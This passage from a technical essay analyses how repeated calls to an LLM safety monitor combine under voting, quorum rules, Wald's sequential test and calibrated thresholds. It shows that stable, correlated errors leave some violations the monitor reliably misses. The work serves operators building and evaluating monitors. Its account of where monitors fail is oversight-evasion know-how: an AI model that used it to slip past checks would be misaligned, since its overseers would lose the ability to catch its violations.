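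| Exactly one right | 37.6% | 28.8% |
| Both wrong | 15.7% | 11.5% |
| Minimum gain from three votes, in points | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Measured gain, in points | 3.22 | 4.65 |

The minimum gains allow for sampling error at 95% confidence. Liu measured the actual gains by making a third call on 1,024 of the draws. The actual gains are several times the minimum because the minimum is calculated for the least favourable set of items that could have produced the same pairs.

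Voting can still help in settings that fail the test. None of 18 further settings (three models at three temperatures on both tasks) would pass, but taking five votes raised accuracy by about two points or more in five of them. For these cases, Liu also fits the model behind the double-pass method, which assumes that item difficulty and the noise in each call are both normally distributed. Its predictions for three and five votes were off by an average of 0.2 points. This model from perception research therefore works well for short answers from small language models, despite its questionable assumption about late noise.

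Both methods require fresh calls. If a server stores an answer and returns it again, the two calls will always agree, and the operator will mistake sampling noise for stable error. When Liu deliberately reused stored answers, the pairs no longer correctly predicted the effect of voting.

### What temperature changes

The 18 settings also show how raising the temperature to get more varied verdicts affects accuracy. The table gives accuracy with one call and with five votes at the lowest and highest temperatures tested.

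| Task and model | One call, 0.2 | Five votes, 0.2 | r, 0.2 | One call, 2.0 | Five votes, 2.0 | r, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI, Llama 3.1-8B | 80.7% | 80.8% | 0.88 | 75.5% | 78.0% | 0.42 |
| QNLI, Phi-4-mini | 83.0% | 83.0% | 0.87 | 80.2% | 82.2% | 0.52 |
| QNLI, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2% | 84.1% | 0.98 | 83.9% | 84.0% | 0.87 |
| QQP, Llama 3.1-8B | 65.3% | 65.3% | 0.87 | 60.2% | 62.7% | 0.23 |
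| QQP, Phi-4-mini | 70.6% | 70.5% | 0.95 | 71.0% | 71.3% | 0.70 |
| QQP, Qwen2.5-7B | 81.2% | 81.2% | 0.97 | 80.9% | 81.0% | 0.86 |

Raising the temperature lowered the correlation in every row and usually increased the gain from voting. But only Phi-4-mini on QQP was clearly more accurate with five votes at the high temperature than with one call at the low one, and the difference was less than a point. In most of the other rows, five votes did not fully make up for the accuracy lost to the extra randomness. For Llama on QQP, the correlations correspond to a ρ of about 0.98 at the low temperature and 0.36 at the high one. Voting had more errors to correct at the high temperature only because the extra randomness had added them, and the stable errors remained.

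Murray and colleagues simulated an observer that explains this result. When it is 70% sure of an answer, it gives that answer 70% of the time instead of always choosing the more likely one. The double-pass method then gives a high estimate of its internal noise, even when its impressions contain none. Practised human observers were more consistent than the simulated one. A monitor that answers in one token at temperature 1 behaves like the simulated observer, since it flags an item on 70% of calls if "yes" has a probability of 70%. Many votes would recover the more probable answer, but so would a single call at temperature zero.

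Lowering a monitor's temperature does not remove its errors. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) had models choose the better of two responses under 48 wordings of the prompt. When they lowered one Qwen model's temperature from 1 to 0, the probability that two calls with the same prompt would disagree fell from 35% to under 1%. The variation due to wording rose nearly fivefold, but remained much smaller than the variation between identical calls had been at temperature 1.

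Suppose the logit for "yes" is one point higher than the logit for "no" under one wording of the prompt and one point lower under another. At temperature 1, the model answers yes 73% of the time with the first wording and 27% with the second, so two calls with the same wording disagree 39% of the time. At temperature zero, two such calls never disagree, but the answer depends entirely on the wording. If each call uses a randomly chosen wording, two calls disagree half the time at any temperature. Lowering the temperature only replaces disagreement between calls with disagreement between wordings, which an operator who always uses one wording would not notice.

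Voting can also change which model looks best. On QNLI, Phi-4-mini at temperature 2 was 0.86 points less accurate than Llama at temperature 0.2 with one call, but 1.04 points more accurate after five votes. Liu concludes that operators should compare models at the number of votes they plan to use. This is sound advice, though in this case one call to Phi-4-mini at temperature 0.2 would be better still. Similarly, in the QNLI setting that passed the test, choosing the prompt at random and taking three votes gave 81.2% accuracy, while one call with the basic prompt gave 84.3% on the same items. A large gain from voting may therefore be a sign that the single call was needlessly noisy.

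### How random the errors are in practice

The chance that a second call corrects a wrong one is one measure of how random the errors are. In Liu's 18 settings, it ranged from 2%, for Qwen at temperature 0.2 on QNLI, to 46%, for Llama at temperature 2 on QQP. In another test, a larger Qwen model wrote out solutions to 496 school mathematics problems twice at temperature 0.7. Both answers were wrong on 32 problems and exactly one was wrong on 23, so a second attempt corrected about 26% of wrong answers. Voting over nine answers raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

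In the study by Chen and colleagues, the errors of the two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, were almost entirely stable. When the evidence did not indicate which restaurant it described, these models rejected between 22% and 37% of correct recommendations. Yet over three runs of every case, each model changed its decision in only about 1% of cases. If they rejected a correct recommendation once, they nearly always rejected it all three times. MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model, changed its decision in 17% of cases, so repeated calls would help it more.

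Other models show much more variation. On one set of comparisons, Feng and colleagues attributed 76% of a Qwen model's total disagreement and 89% of GPT-OSS's to randomness between calls. For Gemma 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the order of the two responses contributed most to disagreement. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) cites an experiment by Ayyagari that ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, mostly in close cases.

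Repeated verdicts alone cannot show how much stable error a judge makes. *The Coin Flip Judge?* attributes 45% of the variance in two judges' scores to noise between calls, and the other 55% to real differences in quality between questions. But a judge that consistently overrates long answers would also produce consistent differences between questions, so some of the 55% may be stable error. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026), which describes an automatic system for writing school tests, acknowledges this problem. Its judge's pass-or-fail verdict changed between repeats on only 2.6% to 6.6% of questions, depending on the format. Three other models were then asked which questions were acceptable, and they often disagreed with one another. To find out how many of a consistent judge's verdicts are wrong, they must be compared with trusted labels.

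### Measuring violating and benign items separately

A monitor's errors may be mostly random on one class and mostly stable on the other, so the two-call test can mislead an operator who combines the classes into one accuracy figure. For example, an operator could call the cautious monitor from earlier twice on each item, where each call has a 30% chance of flagging every violating item and a 2% chance of flagging every benign one.

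| | Exactly one call right | Both calls wrong | Does the test guarantee a gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating items | 42% | 49% | No |
| Benign items | 3.9% | 0.04% | Yes |
| All items, one in 1,000 violating | 4.0% | 0.09% | Yes |

The combined figures guarantee that three votes will improve accuracy, and they do, even though the detection rate falls from 30% to 22%.

A test set with equal numbers of each class would not solve the problem, because the difference between the classes' average accuracies would raise r and make the monitor's errors look more stable than they are within either class. The original double-pass method has a related limitation, because its equations assume that the observer favours neither response. Diependaele and colleagues encountered this when 39 people judged twice, up to several weeks apart, whether each of 500 strings of letters was a Dutch word. The participants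 leaned towards "not a word", so the researchers used equations that treat agreement on words and non-words separately. This also helped to show that responses to rare words were noisy, with only about 50% consistency, even though participants were right about 84% of words overall.

An operator can estimate the stable part of the error on benign items with almost no labels. When one item in 1,000 is violating, more than 99% of the 70% monitor's flags fall on benign items, so the operator can rerun the monitor once on each of 300 randomly chosen flagged items. About 10% will be flagged again if false alarms are purely random, and about 39% if ρ is 0.6. The margin of error on the measured percentage is less than six points.

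Pairs of calls give a better estimate of how much of a monitor's error is random than the spread of vote shares does. With only a few calls per item, vote shares differ by chance even when all items have the same flag rate. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by giving a model identical prompts under different labels. With two calls each, the simple estimate showed an effect of wording even though the wording was identical. A correction based on agreement between separate calls reduced the estimated effect to about zero.

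Violating items are harder to measure because the operator needs labelled violations that the monitor missed. With 50 labelled violations and a detection rate of 70%, a first call misses about 15. If a second call catches seven of those, the estimated chance of correcting a miss is 47%, with a margin of about 25 points either way. More calls on the same violations would narrow that margin somewhat. With 20 calls on each of the 50, or 1,000 in total, the operator would also identify the violations that the monitor almost never flags.

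## What shared errors do to each rule

Violations that a monitor almost never flags weaken every rule for combining verdicts, and so do benign items that it flags on most calls. Suppose the 70% monitor flags two thirds of violating items on 95% of calls and the other third on only 20%, and flags nine tenths of benign items on 3% of calls and the remaining tenth on 73%. The average rates are still 70% and 10%, as in the earlier tables, but verdicts on the same item now have a correlation of 0.60 among violating items and 0.49 among benign ones. A second call on the same item repeats a miss 72% of the time and a false alarm 54% of the time, compared with 30% and 10% if calls were independent.

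The table compares each quorum for five calls with the results under independence.

| Flags required | Detection, independent | Detection, stable errors | False positives, independent | False positives, stable errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 89.1% | 41% | 22.7% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 75.4% | 8.1% | 10.6% |
| 3 | 83.7% | 68.5% | 0.86% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 65.4% | 0.05% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 16.8% | 51.6% | 0.001% | 2.1% |

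Every rate has moved towards the single-call rate of 70% or 10%, and two have gone slightly past it. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) proves that, with a fixed number of votes, the rates for every quorum approach the single-call rates as the correlation approaches 1. It also shows that the strictest and most lenient quorums each lose their main advantage. The paper labels the classes the other way round, so its unanimous-approval rule corresponds to acting on any flag here. Acting on any flag now misses 11% of violations instead of 0.2%. Requiring all five flags produces about 20,700 false alarms in the stream of a million items, instead of ten.

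The majority rule compares least favorably with a single call. It catches 685 of the 1,000 violations and raises 87,600 false alarms, while one call per item catches 700 and raises 99,900. An operator who switched from one call to the majority rule would pay for five times as many calls, miss 15 more violations and remove only 12% of the false alarms.

### Why more votes do not rescue the majority

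As the number of calls grows, the vote share approaches the item's flag rate, so the majority verdict depends only on whether that rate is above or below one half.

| Calls | Violating items flagged | Benign items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 69.7% | 8.4% |
| 5 | 68.5% | 8.8% |
| 9 | 67.3% | 9.3% |
| Unlimited | 66.7% | 10.0% |

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested this limit on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with 13 open models and up to 30 calls per question. Voting improved accuracy very little when the models answered directly. Their predictions, which treated calls as independent only once the question is fixed, were within half a point of the results on average. They also proved a bound for yes-or-no verdicts. If the average flag rate in a class is m and the verdict correlation is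 r, unlimited voting can change the share flagged by at most 2m(1 − m)(1 − r). For the violating items in the example, the bound is 17 percentage points in either direction, and the share flagged actually falls by 3.3 points.

Philosophers reached a similar limit by thinking about courts. Condorcet's theorem treats each juror's vote as a separate signal about whether the defendant is guilty. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that real jurors all hear the same evidence, which can mislead them all, for example if the wind carries an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. Suppose an observer knows the defendant is guilty and learns that ten jurors have voted to acquit. The observer will conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit too. So the votes are not independent given the defendant's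 guilt, though they can be independent given the evidence.

Dietrich and List assume that each juror has a better than even chance of reading the evidence as an ideal observer would. Under this assumption, a growing majority approaches the ideal reading with certainty. The probability that its verdict is correct approaches only the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Let p be the base rate, g the probability that the evidence points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and h the probability that it does so when the defendant is innocent. If jurors are equally good at reading all evidence, the probability of guilt after a unanimous guilty verdict approaches, as the jury grows,

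p × g / (p × g + (1 − p) × h)

If g is 70%, h is 10% and one defendant in 1,000 is guilty, the probability of guilt is 0.7%, the same as after one flag from the 70% monitor. In Condorcet's model, a unanimous guilty vote from a large enough jury would make guilt almost certain.

Repeated calls to a monitor share both the transcript and the model's habits, and either can cause shared errors. On some transcripts, the model's habits make each call more likely than not to misread clear evidence. Adding votes then moves the result towards the monitor's most frequent reading instead of the one the evidence best supports. A better monitor could correct errors of this kind, such as auto mode's mistakes about what users had consented to, but no monitor could reliably judge a deletion if the user had authorised it in a conversation missing from the record.

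The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between independence and competence. The monitor in the example is right more often than not on average across violating items, but its verdicts are independent only within a single item, and on some items it is usually wrong. A later jury theorem by Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann allows for such items. Under its assumptions, accuracy still rises with the number of votes, but toward a limit below 100%. The theorem requires that, for any given distance from 50%, the voters' chance of being right is that far above 50% at least as often as it is that far below. The example fails this requirement because a third of violating items have a flag rate of 20% and none have a rate of 80%, which is why voting lowers detection.

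### How much correlation a majority can tolerate

Krishna Ladha studied Condorcet's theorem with correlated votes in 1992. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato 2016) summarises his result as showing that the majority verdict of a large group is still almost certain to be right if the average correlation between voters is small enough. With many votes, the variance of the vote share is close to m(1 − m)r, where r is now the average correlation. If r falls towards zero as voters join, the variance does too, and the vote share settles at the voters' average accuracy. Pivato proves that this can happen in a large society where each person is connected to relatively few others. A monitor's calls are all on the same text, so the tenth call is as strongly correlated with the first as the second was, and the average correlation doesn't fall as calls are added. In the example, the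 variance of the vote share on violating items can never fall below 0.125, a standard deviation of 35 percentage points.

A majority vote can still approach certainty when the correlation between verdicts is constant. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as voters are added, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that shared circumstances push the voters' accuracy below one half. If they never do, correlation only slows the majority down. For a class of violations with an average flag rate of 70%, every item can have a flag rate of at least 50% only if the verdict correlation is 0.29 or less. Above that, there must be some violations that the monitor misses more often than not, and a majority of any size will usually miss them too. A measured correlation of 0.60 therefore rules out a perfect majority, while 0.20 neither rules it out nor guarantees it.

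The correlations measured for repeated verdicts are mostly well above 0.29. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models each judge ten times whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. On the main set, the correlation within each true class ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Li and Hai estimated the correlation between the hidden scores behind the verdicts, and this correlation is higher than the one between the verdicts themselves. For repeated calls to one model, the median was 1.00 and the mean 0.84. Taking the majority of three such calls lowered their loss measure by only 0.001, while the average loss for majority voting across all their panels was about 0.60.

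### The quorum formula with correlated verdicts

The formula for choosing a quorum based on the harm from errors multiplies together the likelihood ratios of the verdicts. When errors are stable, the second and later verdicts mostly repeat the evidence in the first.

| Flags out of five | Likelihood ratio, independent | Likelihood ratio, stable errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.086 | 1.1 |
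| 2 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 38 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 800 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 16,807 | 25 |

When one item in 1,000 is a violation, an item flagged on all five calls would have a 94% chance of being a violation if the calls were independent. With stable errors, the chance is 2.4%.

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the formula requires three flags and predicts total harm equivalent to about 24,900 false alarms in the stream. The actual harm is about 119,000, which is worse than the 100,000 from never raising an alarm. Requiring all five flags reduces it to about 69,100. It also takes an average of only 1.2 calls on each benign item, because the operator can stop at the first pass verdict.

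A quorum of three flags is never the best choice, however the operator weighs false alarms against missed violations. Lowering the quorum from four to three adds about 910 false alarms for each extra violation caught, while lowering it again to two adds only about 260. An operator who accepts the first change should therefore accept the second. Exactly three flags are weaker evidence of a violation than exactly two, because benign items with a flag rate of 73% often receive three flags and few violating items do. Pivato notes Shapley and Grofman's finding that, for certain patterns of correlation, a rule could be more reliable than the majority even though an extra vote for an option could turn the decision against it. Li and Hai show that extra votes can weaken the evidence when the correlation differs between the classes. An operator should not build a rule on the reversal in this example,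 because it depends on having only four possible flag rates. With a smoother spread of flag rates, the likelihood ratio could rise steadily with the number of flags, though far more slowly than in the formula.

### False confidence in Wald's test

Wald's test overcounts in the same way and also stops too early. The results below use limits of 1% for false positives and 5% for misses.

| | Independent verdicts | Stable errors |
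|---|---|---|
| Violating items flagged | 96.6% | 68.4% |
| Benign items flagged | 0.48% | 9.8% |
| Average calls, violating items | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Average calls, benign items | 4.2 | 3.4 |

The test makes fewer calls than before because stable errors make the verdicts more consistent, and it counts consistency as evidence. After three straight flags, it multiplies 7 × 7 × 7 to get a likelihood ratio of 343 and raises an alarm. The true ratio is about 15, because the first flag contributes a factor of 7, the second 1.6 and the third 1.3. The test raises an alarm on 98% of the benign items with a flag rate of 73%. It clears 95% of the violating items with a flag rate of 20%, more than half of them after three straight passes. Capping the number of calls would hardly help, since most of the wrong decisions come early.

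The version based on a gambler's stake fails too, even though it allows the operator to stop at any time. Its false positive limit holds only if the bet is fair on benign items after every possible sequence of verdicts. After a benign item is flagged once, the chance of another flag is 54%, so the next bet multiplies the stake by an average of 3.9 (0.54 × 7 + 0.46 × 1/3).

### Why a calibrated threshold keeps its limit

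A threshold calibrated on benign items does not require the calls to be independent, because the procedure uses one score per item, however many calls went into it. Stable errors change the distribution of these scores, but in the same way for calibration items and new ones. The false positive limit therefore holds as long as new benign items resemble the calibration set and the operator scores them in the same way, with the same number of calls.

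The items still need to be independent of one another. Five calls on each of 200 items provide 200 observations, not 1,000. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compares a test that pools all the judges' votes with one that counts each judged pair once, and finds that they can lead to different conclusions. Several transcripts from the same user or task may also provide fewer independent observations than their number suggests. Zhang and Martinez used at most one answer to each question for this reason.

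Stable errors reduce the number of violations that the threshold catches. In the running example, with five calls and a 5% limit, the lowest usable quorum is five flags, which catches 52% of violations. If the calls were independent, a quorum of three would meet the limit and catch 84%. With a 1% limit, no quorum out of five calls works, because 2.1% of benign items receive all five flags. More calls help here, as the following table shows for a calibration set large enough to reveal the true rates.

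| Calls | Flags required to meet a 1% limit | Violating items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | none possible | 0% |
| 10 | 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 18 | 62% |
| Unlimited | share between 73% and 95% | 66.7% |

The additional calls separate violating items that the monitor flags on 95% of calls from benign items that it flags on 73%. A majority vote cannot separate them because both rates are above one half. But detection cannot exceed two thirds at this limit, because the monitor flags the remaining violating items on only 20% of calls, and no threshold on the vote share can catch them without also flagging those benign items.

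### Choosing the quorum from real repeated calls

The simplest repair is still to count the errors at each quorum on labelled items, since the counts include the effect of correlation without any model of it. This is difficult because labelled violations are scarce. With 50 of them, the detection rate at each quorum has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, which may be too wide to rank neighbouring quorums. False positive rates are easier to measure and would be enough to reveal the problem in the example. The formula predicts five straight flags on one benign item in 100,000, so finding about 20 such items in a set of 1,000 would be decisive evidence that the errors are correlated.

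Li and Hai tested whether accounting for correlation leads to better quorums on new items. They collected 174,384 verdicts from 28 models on four tasks: checking mathematical solutions, computer programs, the truth of answers to misleading questions, and claims against evidence. They estimated each model's error rates and the correlations on half of the items, chose a quorum for each panel, and measured the loss on the other half. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the quorum by cost while assuming independence lowered this to 52.50, and including the correlations lowered it to 50.77. Including the correlations changed the chosen quorum in 41% of cases.

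On these figures, an operator gains more from considering costs than from modelling correlation. But Li and Hai tested mostly panels of different models, and the cost-weighted odds of a violation in their tests ranged from one quarter to four. In the running example, with a cost ratio of 100, those odds are one tenth. Few items in the example justify an alarm, so the decision depends on how strong the evidence is when nearly every call returns a flag, which is where correlation distorts it most.

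### Fitting a beta-binomial model

An operator with too few violations to count errors at every quorum can fit a model with one additional number, the correlation. The beta-binomial model assumes that each item's flag rate comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and that calls are independent once the item's flag rate is fixed. For a class with average flag rate m and verdict correlation r, the two parameters of the beta distribution are

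a = m(1 − r)/r and b = (1 − m)(1 − r)/r

The probability of k flags in n calls is then C(n, k) × B(k + a, n − k + b)/B(a, b), where B is the beta function, available in any statistics package. When r is close to 0, the result is close to the one for independent calls. When r is close to 1, nearly all items receive either no flags or n flags.

The next table gives the model's predictions for the running example, using only the two averages and the two correlations.

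| Flags required | Detection, actual | Detection, beta-binomial | False positives, actual | False positives, beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.1% | 86.2% | 22.7% | 21.3% |
| 2 | 75.4% | 78.3% | 10.6% | 13.0% |
| 3 | 68.5% | 71.1% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 63.0% | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 51.6% | 51.3% | 2.1% | 2.3% |

None of the model's predictions is off by more than three points, even though the example's flag rates do not follow a beta distribution. At a cost ratio of 100, the model correctly recommends five flags. However, it predicts that a majority will detect slightly more than a single call, and the majority actually detects slightly less. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) proves that under this model, if a single voter is right more than half the time, the accuracy of a majority of three falls steadily from Condorcet's value to that of a single voter as the correlation rises.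 The model therefore cannot represent a case where voting makes accuracy worse when average accuracy is above one half. The same study found a correlation of 0.96 between stock-market predictions by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% if their errors had been independent.

Zhang and Martinez used the beta-binomial model to estimate a judge's error rates without any labels, which is a harder task. A wrong answer in their data corresponds to a violating item, and a rejection corresponds to a flag. The usual model, which assumes independent verdicts, underestimated the sum of the two error rates in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and question set, typically by 31 percentage points. None of its 95% intervals for the miss rate contained the true value. When verdicts are strongly correlated, many items get either no flags or ten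 out of ten, and if the verdicts are assumed to be independent, such agreement implies that the judge is accurate. With the beta-binomial model, about 90% of the intervals on the main set contained the true value, but they were about twelve times as wide as the usual model's.

Estimating the correlation without labels requires at least five calls per item, because two very different monitors can produce exactly the same distribution of flag counts over four calls. In Zhang and Martinez's example, one judge accepts 15% of the wrong answers when half of all answers are correct, and the other accepts 38% when only a quarter are correct. Five calls are usually enough in principle to tell such cases apart, but not in practice when the correlation is very high. In simulations with a correlation of 0.90 and error rates that added up to 25%, the model's estimates of that sum averaged about 6%, even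 with ten calls per item.

Fitting the model without labels would be especially risky when violations are rare. In the running example, almost all items are benign, and the monitor flags one group of these on 3% of calls and the other on 73%. A two-class model would probably label the second group as violations and estimate a base rate of about 10% instead of 0.1%. The operator therefore needs labelled items of both classes, even if only a few.

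### Learning the evidence in a whole sequence

Wald's error limits hold even when verdicts are dependent, provided the likelihood ratio is correct for the whole sequence of verdicts so far. The operator can therefore keep Wald's stopping limits and replace the sum of separate contributions with an estimate of how much more often that sequence occurs on violating items than on benign ones. E-valuator does this for scores along a growing record. For repeated calls on a finished item, the order of the verdicts does not matter, so the operator only needs to estimate one ratio for each combination of flag count and call count.

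The corrected test needs much more evidence. In the running example, raising an alarm takes eleven straight flags and clearing an item takes eleven straight passes, up from three each. If the flag rates followed the fitted beta distributions, it would take about 38 straight flags or 140 straight passes. Errors in the estimated ratios also matter more over such long sequences. An operator will therefore need to cap the number of calls, perhaps at five or ten. The cap limits the expense, but Wald's error limits no longer hold for the items it cuts short. To keep a false positive limit, the operator can calibrate the final threshold on benign items that have gone through the same procedure, including the cap.

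### Items on which the monitor is reliably wrong

None of these repairs changes how the monitor reads an item. Zhang and Martinez gave their model the true labels of some items. The labels greatly improved its estimate of the share of correct answers when the judge was weak, but did not improve its ranking of the unlabelled items. An operator who knows that a monitor misses a third of violations still cannot tell from that figure which of the items it passed are violations.

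The nine models in Kohli's panel shared a tendency to report contradictions where there were none. This accounted for 51% of the mistakes on the sentence pairs that all nine judges got wrong, although only 16.5% of all pairs were contradictions. Counting votes could not reveal the tendency, because the judges agreed. An operator who found it by reading labelled mistakes could change the prompt, or add a monitor or a program that doesn't share it.

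With the original monitor alone, the operator can only decide whether catching the remaining violations is worth the false alarms. Even with unlimited calls, catching the 333 violations with a 20% flag rate requires a threshold below 20%, which also flags the 99,900 benign items with a 73% flag rate. That is 300 false alarms for each additional violation caught.
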